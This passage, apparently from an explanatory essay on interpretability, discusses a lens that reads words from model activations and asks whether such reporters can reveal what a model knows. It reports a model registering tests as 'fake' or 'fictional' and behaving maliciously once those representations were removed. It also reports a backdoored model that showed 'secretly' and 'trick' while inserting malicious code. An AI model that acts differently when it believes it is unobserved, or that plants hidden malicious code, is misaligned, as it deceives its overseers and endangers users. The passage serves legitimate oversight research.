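A result from a single prompt would reflect both the model's general readiness to use a word and the influence of that particular prompt. Averaging over many contexts is meant to isolate the general readiness.

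When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. In a model that others had trained to insert malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". An outside article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the basic method but not the paper's broader claims about how models reason.

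Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens picks out. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is fairly good news for reading a model's deliberations, since the part that supports such reasoning seems to be what the model can put into words. However, most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. Many of these may be harmless, such as those that track parts of speech, but the lens cannot show that all of them are.

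The lens also doesn't distinguish what the model treats as true from what it is ready to talk about. If the lens showed "safe" while a predictor processed the vault's footage, the word could mean that the diamond is safe or that the owner will say it is.

### Facts that people already have words for

These experiments mostly test whether a reporter behaves like a direct translator or a human simulator. They provide much less evidence about ontology mismatch, because the researchers could state every planted secret in a short sentence, and the models had already learned human concepts from human writing. A probe for "true" or an oracle that names a secret word has to find the right representation, but it probably doesn't have to build the concept from unfamiliar parts.

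One example from Gurnee and colleagues comes somewhat closer to a mismatch. When the model was given only a protein's raw sequence, a string of letters that means nothing to most readers, the lens identified the protein's biological function in the model's activations. As with the drone's laser data, the conclusion was readable even though the evidence wasn't. But biologists already had a word for the function, and the lens can only return words, so it can't identify a concept that has no name in any language. In its basic form, it also can't represent a concept that takes more than one token to write, although the paper describes extensions for short phrases.

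None of these experiments trains a predictor on data without human descriptions and then tests a reporter on an object that the predictor represents differently than people do. The study of planetary orbits described earlier gives a small indication of what might happen, though its network was not a language model. A linear readout was less accurate at recovering the forces that people use to explain the orbits than at recovering the ellipses that the network had learned to fit. The researchers could measure this shortfall only because they could calculate the true forces in every case.
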